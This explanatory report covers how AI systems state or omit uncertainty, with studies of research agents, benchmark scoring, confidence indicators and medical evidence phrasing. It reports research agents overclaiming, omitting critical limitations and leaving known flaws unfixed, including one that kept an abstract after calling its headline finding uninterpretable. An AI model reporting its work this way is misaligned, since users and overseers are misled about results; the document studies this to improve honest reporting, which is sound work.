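### Limits missing from research reports

Research agents have much more room for caveats, but they leave out important ones too. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of a model and the software that runs it on 100 research tasks. The agents searched the literature, ran experiments and wrote reports. An AI judge then compared each report with the agent's code, data and logs.

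Each combination attempted every task once, so the figures for each model are both counts out of 100 runs and percentages.

| Model | Overclaimed | Omitted critical limitations | Found a serious flaw but did not fix it | Reviewed its work superficially |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88 | 79 | 60 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86 | 60 | 84 | 18 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 81 | 63 | 84 | 40 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 80 | 62 | 92 | 41 |
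| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77 | 70 | 82 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72 | 52 | 87 | 37 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72 | 55 | 84 | 36 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 69 | 57 | 87 | 60 |
| All 800 runs | 625 (78.1%) | 498 (62.2%) | 660 (82.5%) | 319 (39.9%) |

More thorough reviews did not lead to fewer overclaims. Claude Opus 4.8 had by far the fewest superficial reviews but the second-highest number of overclaims, while GPT-5 Mini had the most superficial reviews and the fewest overclaims. This pattern is tentative because there were only eight combinations, and GPT-5 Mini and Gemini ran in different software from the rest. It is consistent with the fourth column, which shows how often agents wrote down a serious problem and delivered the conclusion anyway. Gemini's lower figure in that column may only mean that it found fewer problems, since it also omitted the most limitations.

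In one run, an agent compared two ways of forecasting the load on heating and cooling systems, a simple method and a neural network. Its abstract opened with the result that the simple method's error was 22.4% lower. However, the network had learned so little that it barely beat predicting the average every time. The agent noticed this in its review and wrote that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable", but it left the abstract unchanged, so anyone who read only the abstract would not have known about the problem.

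The setup somewhat encouraged the judge to find fault, because its instructions called for 25 to 40 distinct problems per run and a program rejected reviews with too few. But on 50 runs that human experts also labelled, the judge recorded slightly fewer failures overall than they did, and about 85% of its labels matched theirs. Fei and colleagues do not report agreement separately for omitted limitations, so small differences between models mean little.

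Most of the agents' reports lacked a critical caveat, even though the instructions printed in the paper required a section on limitations, a review in the voice of a sceptical peer reviewer, and a conclusion that would "hedge honestly if the evidence is weak".

### Scoring that rewards a guess

One widely discussed explanation is that developers train and select models using tests that reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument formally. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better on average than saying "I don't know" whenever *p* is above zero.

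Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If only correct answers count, a model that declines those 40 questions would score 60, and one that guesses would score about 70. The model that guesses would rank higher on a leaderboard, even though it gave about 30 wrong answers and the other gave none.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may rate that response below a fair answer that contains invented facts. This scoring rewards guessing, and letting a model search does not change that, because a guess can still earn credit when the search finds nothing useful.

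Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in each question and subtract *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for an answer becomes:

Average score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the target. At a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3). The guesser in the example would now score 60 + 10 − 90 = −20, while the model that declined would still score 60. Kalai and colleagues want such targets added to established benchmarks, because a few separate tests of honesty would have little influence compared with the many tests that reward guessing.

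The arithmetic is sound, but the link to real models' behaviour is an inference, because Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under both scoring rules and compare the results. The high guessing rates given earlier for some current models fit their account but could have other causes.

The argument also explains why models guess wrongly better than it explains why they leave out caveats. For example, a model might answer, "The supplement seems to help, but I could not open ten of the articles." A grader who checks only whether the conclusion is right would probably give this the same mark as a plain "yes". Ordinary scoring gives the model no reason to add the caveat, but it doesn't clearly penalise the model for adding it.

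Better scoring would not eliminate errors. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained on only accurate text should still get some facts wrong. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, it should invent at least about 20% of birthdays before any further training. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a separate proof that no language model can avoid such errors on every possible input, and concludes that developers should manage and disclose them. It also cites evidence that larger models can judge their own answers reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which suggests that they often have information about their likely errors that they could disclose.

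### Raters, length and format

Developers also train models on people's ratings of answers. If raters prefer confident prose, a model can earn a higher rating by leaving out caveats. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this happens, citing earlier work for the claim that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The reward model, which is trained on these ratings and then scores answers automatically during training, learns to score confident answers higher too. Using another language model as the grader can make the problem worse.

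Raters' preference for confident answers would penalise caveats directly, unlike benchmark scoring, so it is a better candidate for explaining why models leave them out. But the evidence that it penalises caveats is indirect. Raters could prefer confident answers in general without disliking a short, specific statement that ten articles would not open. They might even reward it as a sign of care. To find out, a developer could show raters pairs of answers that differ only in that sentence, then train one model on the resulting ratings and another on ratings that give credit for accurate caveats.

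Length limits are another plausible cause. A model told to answer in two sentences may use both for the conclusion. OpenAI made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise for some users on 29 October 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), but the announcement gives no figures on whether caveats became rarer. None of the three studies of omitted conflicts and limitations tested the effect of a length limit. The research reports omitted limitations even though they had a section for them, which suggests that extra space would not be enough. A developer can easily test the effect of length by asking the same questions with and without a word limit and counting the important limitations mentioned in each set of answers.

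Output formats have the clearest effect, at least for agents that act through tools, because users can't learn about a result's limits from a command with no accompanying text. Even for these agents, Pandey observed only one arrangement and did not test whether they would use a field for caveats if one were added.

The research reports point to another cause: agents often don't have to revise an answer when a review finds a problem with it. The agent with the faulty neural network had already diagnosed the problem, but the software didn't require it to change the abstract before delivering the report. Better training might make an agent more likely to make such changes, but a developer can also build the requirement into the software.

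### What developers' rules ask for

The companies' published rules do not endorse leaving out these limits. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a model should mention a doubt that would or should affect the user's behaviour, while under Anthropic's constitution, its caveats should reflect how confident it actually is. OpenAI's rule would allow the model to leave out a doubt that would not change the user's decision, and Anthropic's might not. Both seem to require the model to mention the ten unread articles in the supplement case, because an unqualified "yes" would convey too much confidence and could affect whether someone buys the product.

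OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. The announcement, as reproduced by Releasebot, lists "honesty and transparency" among five values that now organise the guidance. The revision also changes the guidance on how models should control and communicate side effects. That matters for agents like Pandey's, which could run commands that migrate a database or delete an account without telling the user.

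These documents describe intended behaviour, but models do not always follow them. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call OpenAI's rules a "north star" and present tests that measure how closely its models follow them.

Businesses that build on a model can also change its behaviour. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* explains that most of the spec's rules are guidelines that users and developers can override. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that customisation should never override principles above the guideline level. How far a company may suppress caveats therefore depends partly on the level of the rule that calls for them. A shop that tells its assistant to sound brief and positive might unintentionally remove useful warnings, so developers should test the finished product as well as the underlying model.

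### Remedies and their measured effects

A developer should first find out how much of the problem comes from the system leaving out limits it can recognise. One way is to give the system questions whose sources are known to conflict, collect its ordinary answers, and then ask it directly whether the sources disagree. Suppose it recognises the conflict in 90 of 100 cases but mentions it in only 40 of its answers, all of them among the 90. Better reporting could fix up to 50 answers, but the other 10 need better detection. The test should also include sources that agree, to measure how often the direct question produces a false alarm.

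For agents that send commands, the most obvious remedy is a required field for unresolved problems. The software would reject any command or answer that left the field empty, and would show the field's contents to the user. In two of Pandey's runs, Llama 3.1 8B did something similar by returning the data in the required format and then adding a note about the user's preference. But extra text after structured data can break the program that reads it, so a dedicated field is safer.

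The research reports show why a field alone may not be enough, because an agent can fill it with minor points and leave out the one that matters. Where possible, the software should therefore supply the facts from its own records and leave the model to explain their effect. For the invented supplement answer, the fields could be:

| Field | Filled in from | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Documents not opened | Search log | Ten articles behind paywalls |
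| Claims with evidence on both sides | Record of claim checks | "The supplement helps people fall asleep faster": 12 documents for, 6 against |
| Effect on the conclusion | The model's explanation | The ten articles could reverse the balance |

The system could then compare the finished answer with these fields and send it back if an important entry is missing. The check must be able to block the answer. In Fei and colleagues' study, the agents already reviewed their own work, but in 660 of the 800 runs they found a serious flaw and did not correct it. Fei and colleagues suggest rejecting a report until the agent changes either the faulty result or the claim based on it. For conflicting instructions, Pandey recommends a separate program that compares them before they reach the model, so that the system can ask the user which to follow.

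Neither study tested its proposal. Fei and colleagues explicitly leave open whether changes to the surrounding software can make up for the models' failure to act on their own criticism. The best measured effects come from two experiments described earlier, in which models classified a conflict before answering or matched each claim to the full text of its sources. Both required the model to examine the evidence as a separate task. It seems reasonable to expect the same approach to help with unread documents, but neither experiment measured this.

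Rules that settle conflicts automatically need particular care because they can also stop an agent from raising those conflicts with the user. When Pandey told the models that the developer's procedure always took precedence, GPT-OSS-20B paused to ask the user in 11 of its roughly 156 runs, down from 31. When the procedure called for an action that the user's stored preferences had forbidden, it followed the procedure in 90% of cases, up from 28%. Llama 3.1 8B, however, raised the conflict somewhat more often under the same rule, in 22 runs instead of 15. A developer who tells a system to prefer newer studies or official websites should therefore also tell it to report any important source that the rule sets aside, and then check that it does.

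## Wording and placing the statement

Software can ensure that an answer includes a limit, but a developer still has to decide how to express it and where to put it. A label, a percentage and a sentence about the same uncertainty can give users quite different impressions.

### Five ways to express a doubt

A system can attach a verbal label to an answer, give a percentage, mark the doubtful passage, describe the evidence in a plain sentence, or leave the doubtful content out. Here is how each could look in the invented supplement case:

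| Form | Invented example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal label | "Low confidence" | Takes a second to read | Gives no reason |
| Percentage | "60% confident" | Allows fine distinctions, and developers can check its calibration | Users disagree about what it measures |
| Marked passage | An orange background behind "works from the first night" | Shows which claim is in doubt | Leaves the doubtful claim on the page |
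| Plain sentence | "Five trials found a benefit and four did not" | Gives users a reason they can weigh | Takes up space |
| Omission | The system drops the claim that there are no side effects | Removes the error | Users may not know that anything is missing |

Developers can combine these forms, but only a sentence can explain the limit, how it affects the conclusion and what to do next. The other forms can only draw attention to a problem or remove it.

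### What users take "85% confident" to mean

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren and colleagues studied such indicators through interviews, a survey and an experiment. All the participants were in the United States and already used AI. Four of the six authors worked at Meta at the time.

For the interviews, they showed eight people aged 16 to 29 mock-ups of a chatbot discussing the side effects of a drug. In one design, the chatbot's replies carried confidence scores of 85% and 30%. The participants understood AI confidence in at least five ways:

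| Reading | What "85% confident" would then mean |
|---|---|
| Chance of being correct | The answer has a 15% chance of being wrong |
| Share of the answer that is accurate | In an answer with 20 statements, 17 are right and 3 are wrong |
| Share of the answer that comes from the source | The model added the other 15% |
| Agreement among sources | Most of the sources agree |
| Checking already done | The user does not need to check the answer |

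The last reading is the most dangerous, because someone who thinks the system has already verified an answer will probably check it less. A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each reading is, but their different readings show that a number without an explanation is ambiguous. A system that gives a number should state what the number measures and how the system arrived at it. One participant suggested highlighting the least certain parts of the answer instead of giving a single score for the whole answer.

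The participants also wanted sources, preferably with the relevant excerpt in a panel that opens beside the claim. Some admitted they wouldn't always click through to a full page, especially when they were in a hurry.

The survey covered 1,000 adults who used AI at least once a month. In total, 947 said they sometimes checked the AI's answers, 39 never did and 14 always did. Those who checked mostly searched online or looked at the sources the AI provided. Asking the AI how confident it was and comparing several chatbots were the least common methods. Yet 79% thought it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about a health question, and 59% thought the same about everyday questions.

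People therefore seem to want to know about doubts but prefer to judge the evidence themselves, which favours plain sentences about the evidence over scores. Their answers may overstate how much they check, though, since users in the Pew study hardly ever clicked on a source.

### How little the indicators changed

In the experiment, 5,151 adults each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot's answer. It explained how to care for a snake plant, solved a physics problem or gave the dose of a blood pressure drug, and it was either right or wrong. Some participants saw no indicator. The others saw one of these five:

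- a small label giving high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

Participants rated the answer and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales. Warren and colleagues then revealed whether the answer was correct and asked about trust again.

On average, people rated the accuracy of answers marked with high confidence at 3.77 and those marked with low confidence at 3.62. That gap of 0.15 points is about a sixth of a standard deviation, and about as large as the gap between correct answers (3.78) and incorrect ones (3.63). Most people evidently could not spot the errors themselves, so an accurate indicator could have helped them a good deal. But even answers marked with low confidence were rated well above the midpoint of 3 on average.

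The differences between the indicators were small too. Confidence labels and source icons produced slightly more initial trust than percentages, although most of the interviewees had preferred percentages. More trust is not necessarily better here, since many of the answers were wrong. Participants who saw source icons with a sentence gave the highest average rating for having enough information to judge the answer (3.50, compared with 3.34 for the bubble). Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on their trust.

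At that point, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence marking and 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one, counting right and wrong answers together. Across both markings, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Warren and colleagues report that trust fell most after wrong answers marked high-confidence. Part of the difference may be that the high-confidence marking had raised trust beforehand, so it had further to fall.

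One argument for cautious indicators is that users judge a confident error more harshly than a hesitant right answer. This is a reason to avoid overstating confidence, but it only weakly supports understating it. A system that showed 60% confidence for claims that are right 85% of the time would be badly calibrated and could lead users to reject good answers.

The experiment measured impressions of a single screenshot, and participants had no decision to make. Its low-confidence sentences were also vague. The warning for the physics problem was that "There may be disagreement in the math world", an implausible doubt about Newton's second law. None of the sentences identified a missing document or a specific conflict between studies. The small effects are therefore good evidence against relying on generic indicators, but they don't show how well a specific limitation statement would work.

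### Warnings that people like

In a survey from 8 to 14 May 2025, Google and the Ad Council Research Institute asked 1,503 people in the United States about the wording of warnings (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). About 70% already believed that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

In a study by Kelley and colleagues, participants read invented product notices and used one digital highlighter for words they liked or found helpful and another for words they disliked or found unhelpful. They responded poorly to general warnings such as "AI can make mistakes" and well to requests such as "Double-check for accuracy!" The researchers therefore advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to give clear advice on checking results. They add that new users may still need the general reminder.

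A sentence that participants liked may not work, and a warning they disliked might still prevent a mistake. The survey did not measure whether anyone who read "double-check" went on to check anything, and participants used the same highlighter for wording they liked and wording they found helpful. They also liked phrases such as "constantly improving" and "rigorous testing", which may reassure them about the product but can't help them judge a particular answer.

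Google also has an interest in the wording, because a company that sells AI products benefits from notices that sound positive, praise its testing and leave the checking to the user. This is a good reason to want independent tests before adopting Kelley and colleagues' advice to tell users how the models are improving. It doesn't make their results wrong, though, and they warn against putting too much of the burden on users.

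A request to verify can become a blanket disclaimer if it is the same under every answer. Several participants wanted to know exactly what to do. One wrote that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI" and asked for quick ways to check them. A specific request, such as "Check whether the trials included people with insomnia", would give such a user somewhere to start.

A specific statement could also help people who check only when something looks wrong. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 99 said they checked if a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. They probably wouldn't check the careless supplement answer, because nothing in it looks odd.

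### Highlighting doubtful content or leaving it out

A system that doubts a claim can also remove it. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested this with 148 employees of one company, who each read four AI-written biographies of little-known people. On average, 43% of the facts in the original biographies were wrong. Each participant saw one of five versions:

| Version | Trust in the system (1–5) | Correct judgements |
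|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 78% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| Doubtful parts replaced with "[..]" | 3.87 | 86% |
| Doubtful parts made vaguer | 3.87 | 90% |

The vaguer version would say only that someone moved to another country in the 1950s, rather than that he moved to Paris in 1950. After each biography, participants used the text and a link to Wikipedia to judge whether a statement about the person was correct.

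Both ways of hiding doubtful content led to more trust than the other three versions, and to more correct judgements than highlighting the doubtful parts. They also led to more correct judgements than the original text, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that hiding doubtful content leads to better judgements than leaving it unmarked. No version significantly changed how often participants opened the Wikipedia link.

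One argument for hiding a claim that the system has good reason to think is false is that showing it in orange leaves the user to work out whether it is true. Highlighting can also make users doubt correct content. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance, the acceptance of wrong answers, but also led people to reject more right ones.

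However, the test favored hiding, because Do and Geyer used error labels from human annotators and treated them as perfect. A real system has to rely on an automatic checker, and one with as many false alarms as Ren's first detector would remove a lot of correct text. Participants also knew almost nothing about the people in the biographies, so they were unlikely to notice if something important was missing. Do and Geyer exclude high-stakes decisions from their conclusions.

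A system can leave out a claim that it cannot support and the user does not need. In the invented supplement case, it could drop the claim that the supplement works from the first night, because the cited trial contradicts it. It should not drop a claim that answers part of the question without telling the user. A user who asked about side effects needs to know that the system found nothing about them. Omission is also the wrong way to handle conflicting evidence or unread documents. If the system left out the six documents against the supplement, it would give the careless answer again.

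Making a claim vaguer has similar limits. "The supplement may affect sleep" is safer than "the supplement helps people fall asleep faster", but it no longer answers the question. Do and Geyer suggest a compromise that hides the content but lets users reveal it by moving the mouse over the gap.

### Words of estimative probability

Intelligence analysts had trouble with words for uncertainty long before AI developers did. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes a 1951 American intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Kent, who had helped write the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about a 65% chance of an attack, much higher than the official had assumed. When Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the phrase, their answers ranged from 20%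 to 80%.

Kent and a colleague responded with a short scale. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" about 30%, and "almost certainly not" about 7%. They had started with 11 expressions but used fewer because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions. Kent gave "possible" no number, reserving it for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out variants such as "distinct possibility".

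In a survey from the same period, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what odds they attached to various words (*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*). The table gives the analysts' most common answers and the share of analysts who answered within 10 percentage points of each.

| Expression | Most common answer | Share within 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
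| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| May | 50% | 73% |
| Might | 50% | 66% |
| Suggests | 60% | 58% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

Wark counted agreement of 70% or more as a consensus, a threshold that "probably" easily met and "possibly" did not. The policy officers, who read the analysts' reports, tended to assign lower odds than the analysts did. Both groups were professionals who used such words every day, and members of the public may well disagree more.

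Words for quantities were unclear too. Between 27% and 40% of the analysts declined to put a number on "several", "few" or "many", and the most common range for "many" was 10 to 1,000. A system that has counted its documents has no reason to use such words, since "five of the nine trials" is about as short as "several trials" and far clearer.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that a fixed vocabulary makes language falsely precise. They also pointed out that many readers pick up only the general sense, however carefully a writer chooses the words. Kent reluctantly accepted this. So a developer can't define "probably" on a help page and expect users to remember the definition. If the system has a well-calibrated probability, it can put the number beside the word, as in "this is probably the current rule (about 75% likely)". Otherwise, it should describe the evidence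 without giving a number.

### Standard phrases from medical reviews

Odds tell the user how likely a claim is, but not how good the evidence is. Medical reviewers usually rate the evidence with a system called GRADE, which has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, list five things that can lower the rating:

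- flaws in the studies that could bias the result
- results that disagree
- studies of different people, treatments or outcomes from those in question
- imprecise estimates, often because the studies are small
- signs that unfavourable studies were never published

Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, provide standard phrases that combine the certainty of the evidence with the size of the effect. Both are necessary, since "the supplement probably works" doesn't tell a user whether it saves two minutes or forty. Applied to the invented supplement, the phrases would be:

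| Certainty | If the effect is moderate | If there is little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| High | The supplement reduces the time it takes to fall asleep | The supplement results in little to no difference in that time |
| Moderate | The supplement probably reduces it | The supplement probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | The supplement may reduce it | The supplement may result in little to no difference |
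| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect |

AI systems should state findings backed by high-certainty evidence without a qualifier, because hedging a well-established finding makes it look as doubtful as a weak one.

Santesso and colleagues tested draft phrases in workshops and a survey of 110 people who produce or use systematic reviews. Respondents found that "we are uncertain" could be misinterpreted and preferred "the evidence is uncertain". The difference matters for an AI system because "I am uncertain" could mean that the model can't interpret good evidence. Between 45% and 50% of respondents found phrases with several qualifiers unacceptable, such as those describing a small, possibly unimportant reduction, and some said that "appears" sounded supernatural.

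Santesso and colleagues kept "suggests" as an option for low-certainty evidence even though 57% of respondents found it unacceptable and the plan had been to revise any phrase that more than 40% rejected. Wark's analysts also could not agree on what the word means, so AI systems would do better to avoid it.

"May" is harder to replace. In GRADE, it marks low-certainty evidence, but some of the survey's respondents complained that it could equally mean "may not", and Wark's analysts typically read it as a 50% chance. The survey's respondents were mainly specialists, who were asked which phrases they found acceptable, so the results don't show what the public understands by them. The safest solution is to use "may" once and give the reason straight after, as in "The supplement may help, but the trial results conflict."

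For the invented supplement, "may" seems about right, because the trials conflict and at least one is very small. But none of GRADE's five reasons covers existing articles that the system failed to open. A reviewer would normally obtain them before rating the evidence. An AI system that can't do so needs to mention them in a separate sentence, because no single word can convey both that the trials disagree and that part of the evidence is missing.

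### Where to put the statement

A limit that affects one claim belongs beside that claim. If the answer mentions the 8-minute gain in the invented trial, the same sentence should include the fact that the trial had only 20 people. A general note about small studies at the end would leave users to work out which claims it applies to.

A limit that could change the conclusion also belongs in the opening, preferably in the same sentence as the conclusion. The *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* has a similar rule for medical reviewers, who should give the certainty of the evidence wherever they report results, including in the abstract and conclusions, and explain their rating. One research agent broke this rule when it admitted in its review that its headline finding was uninterpretable but left its abstract unchanged.

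The opening of a response should answer the user's question. If a paragraph of caveats comes first, users read about the limits of a conclusion they haven't seen yet, and many will skip ahead. An opening such as "The supplement may help, but the trials disagree" gives the answer and its limits together.

Long reports often repeat a conclusion in headings, tables and summaries, and each repetition needs a short form of the qualifier. A heading such as "The supplement improves sleep" would give the wrong impression even if the paragraph below it were carefully qualified. Writers can test the placement by imagining that they sent someone only the sentence with the conclusion. If it would mislead that person, the limit should be moved into the sentence.

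Search terms and dates can stay in the coverage note, but the limit should appear in the answer because few users open the sources. Neither Warren and colleagues nor Do and Geyer compared different places to put the statement within an answer, so developers should test these rules with their own users.

### When to leave a caveat out

Every unnecessary caveat makes the important ones easier to miss. Kent warned that readers may fail to prepare for a serious possibility if a report has dulled them with a lot of trivial ones. A system can usually leave a caveat out in these cases:

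- **The limit cannot change the conclusion or the user's decision.** In the invented supplement case, eight documents support the claim that the supplement comes as a tablet and none contradicts it. That claim needs no qualifier, even though ten documents remain unread.
- **The system can fix the problem.** If a citation leads to the wrong page, the system should correct it, not apologise for it.
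- **The answer has already made the point.** Once the opening says that ten articles would not open, the system does not need to repeat this after every claim.
- **The caveat would fit any answer.** "More research is needed" is true of almost every medical question.

When evidence is missing, a system could draft its conclusion twice, once assuming the evidence supports the claim and once assuming it contradicts the claim. The limit can go in the coverage note if both drafts give the user the same advice, but it belongs in the answer if the advice differs. Nobody seems to have tested this method, but it would take little effort to try.

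Possible serious harm is an exception. If one document reports that the supplement interacts dangerously with a common drug, the AI should mention it even if the evidence is weak, because missing a real danger is much worse than reading one more sentence.

### Three versions of the supplement answer

The poor version adds a confidence score and a blanket disclaimer to the careless answer:

> Yes. Multiple studies show that this supplement helps people fall asleep faster. It has no side effects. Confidence: 85%. AI can make mistakes.

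The over-hedged version avoids these false claims but tells the user very little:

> This supplement may help some people fall asleep somewhat faster, but the evidence appears limited and mixed, and I couldn't access some sources. I can make mistakes and can't give medical advice, so I suggest checking this with a healthcare professional.

This answer would suit hundreds of other products if the user replaced "fall asleep somewhat faster" with "have somewhat fewer headaches". It has plenty of caveats, but none states a limitation specifically enough to be useful.

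The good version is longer, but most of the extra words are about the evidence:

> The supplement may help you fall asleep faster, but the trial results conflict, and ten paywalled articles I could not open might strengthen or weaken the evidence. In five of the nine trials I read, people fell asleep faster, and the other four showed no benefit. Four of the five favourable trials studied people with insomnia, while the four unfavourable ones studied people who sleep well. That may explain the difference, but none of the trials compared the two groups directly. One favourable trial measured an average gain of 8 minutes, but it had only 20 people, so the gain could be due to chance. I found nothing about side effects in the 30 documents I read, which does not mean there are none. If you have library access, I suggest checking the ten paywalled articles before you rely on the supplement.

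The table explains each change.

| Poor version | Over-hedged version | Good version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | "It is possible that this supplement may" | "may" | One qualifier is enough for low-certainty evidence |
| "multiple studies confirm" | "limited and mixed" | Five trials for, four against | Counts are clearer than vague quantities and show both sides |
| Does not mention the unread articles | "Some sources were unavailable" | Ten articles "might tip the balance either way" | The limit could change the conclusion, so it goes in the opening with its effect |
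| Treats all users alike | "some people" | Separates people with insomnia from people who sleep well | Users can see which trials resemble their own situation |
| Gives no size for the effect | "somewhat faster" | 8 minutes in a trial of 20 people | The size and the weakness of the estimate appear together |
| "It has no side effects" | "individual results may vary" | Nothing found in 30 documents | The log supports a statement about the search, but not about the supplement |
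| "Confidence: 85%" | No score | No score | The number had no stated meaning |
| "AI can make mistakes" | "please verify this information" | Check the ten articles | The next step addresses a limit of this answer |

The good version also leaves out the 12 documents that neither support nor contradict the claim, because they don't affect the conclusion, and the search terms, which are in the coverage note.

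If the product allows only one sentence, the system can use just the opening, which contains the answer, the two most important limits and their effect on the conclusion.

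## Telling users what to do next

The good version of the supplement answer ends by suggesting that the user check the ten paywalled articles. This is action guidance, or advice on what to do next given the limits of the answer. Even an accurate warning can come with advice that doesn't address the limit it describes. For example, if the limit is that the ten articles weren't read, suggesting that the user ask a doctor is unlikely to help, because the doctor probably hasn't read them either. If the limit is that the answer doesn't cover the user's other medicines, reading the articles might not show whether the supplement is safe to take with them.

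### Matching the next step to the limit

Different limits call for different next steps, as these invented examples show:

| Limit | Next step | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | A named source to check | "I found nothing about side effects. The national medicines regulator has a safety page for this ingredient." |
| Gap in source coverage | A specific further search | "Look up these ten articles through your library, starting with the largest trial." |
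| Conflicting evidence | The fact that would decide it | "The result may depend on whether you have insomnia. If you do, the favourable trials fit you better." |
| Unclear request | A question | "Do you want to fall asleep faster, or wake up less often?" |
| High stakes | A qualified person | "Ask a pharmacist whether you can take this with your blood pressure medicine." |

Choosing what to suggest takes the most thought when sources conflict. The system has to work out which fact would settle the disagreement, or at least show which side applies to the user, and then where to find that fact. Users know whether they have insomnia, for example, and a document may give the date when a new guideline replaced an old one. In the supplement case, though, none of the trials compared people with and without insomnia. If the ten unread articles don't either, the system should tell the user that more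 searching probably won't settle the point.

The patient with the rare disease has nothing more to look up, so useful advice would be about the decision itself, such as which treatment to try first and when to review it with a specialist.

Before the system names a source, it should confirm that the link opens and that the page covers the right subject. If it can read the page, it should do the check itself. Any task it leaves to the user should be small and specific. Respondents to Google's survey also wanted this when they asked for quick ways to check results.

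### Whom to ask, about what and how soon

The over-hedged supplement answer suggested "checking this with a healthcare professional". That could mean a GP, a pharmacist or a sleep clinic, and the wait could be ten minutes or several months. The advice also doesn't tell the user what to ask. Someone who followed it might book a GP appointment, start taking the tablets in the meantime, and then ask whether the supplement works. The GP may be no better able to answer that than the AI.

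Suppose the user also takes a blood pressure medicine. A better version would be:

> Before you take the first tablet, ask a pharmacist whether this supplement is safe with your blood pressure medicine. Bring the list of ingredients.

A pharmacist can probably answer this on the spot, and the user knows that the question has to come before the first tablet.

### Lessons from safety-netting

Doctors have a similar problem when they send a patient home without a certain diagnosis. A cough is probably a passing infection, but is occasionally something serious. In a practice called safety-netting, the doctor tells the patient which signs should bring them back. The GP Roger Neighbour introduced the term in 1987, with three questions for doctors to ask themselves: what should happen if the diagnosis is right, what would show that it is wrong, and what they would do in that case. *Optimising GPs’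 communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up* (Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022) reviews 95 documents on how to give such advice. It recommends explaining the uncertainty, making clear when the patient should worry, and providing material the patient can look at again later.

Safety-netting advice usually takes the form "if x happens then do y", according to *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care*. Nicholson, Mant and Bankhead (2016) write in *Can safety-netting improve cancer detection in patients with vague symptoms?* that patients should understand which symptoms to follow up, and why, when and with whom. An AI system could check its own advice against this list.

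Doctors often leave out parts of safety-netting advice. *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations* (Edwards, Ridd and colleagues, 2019) analysed 318 recorded GP consultations. In *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process* (Cox, Hatfield and Fritz, 2024), 36 hospital doctors were given written cases and asked what they would tell the patient. *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* (Edwards, Caddick and colleagues, 2026) studied 96 recorded GP phone calls.

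| Study | Pieces of advice | Generic only | No timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards, Ridd and colleagues | 390 | 52.8% | 77.7% |
| Cox and colleagues | 78 | 11.5% | 85.9% |
| Edwards, Caddick and colleagues | 93 | 35.5% | 64.5% |

*What is safety-netting?*, an article for GPs, says that doctors do not know what generic advice such as "if it gets worse, come back" means to patients. In one of the 2019 recordings, a GP said, "Any problems, then you know where we are," and the patient replied, "Don't say things like that."

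The hospital doctors usually named specific symptoms, but in 23.1% of cases they did not say whom to contact. They mentioned in only 14 of the 78 pieces of advice that the diagnosis might be wrong, partly because some of them worried about frightening patients or causing unnecessary return visits.

In the 2019 recordings, 73% of the advice GPs gave while closing the consultation was generic, compared with 44% of the advice they gave while planning treatment. An AI system that adds "consult a professional" as a standard last line risks being similarly vague. It should give the next step while discussing the relevant limit, when the details are at hand.

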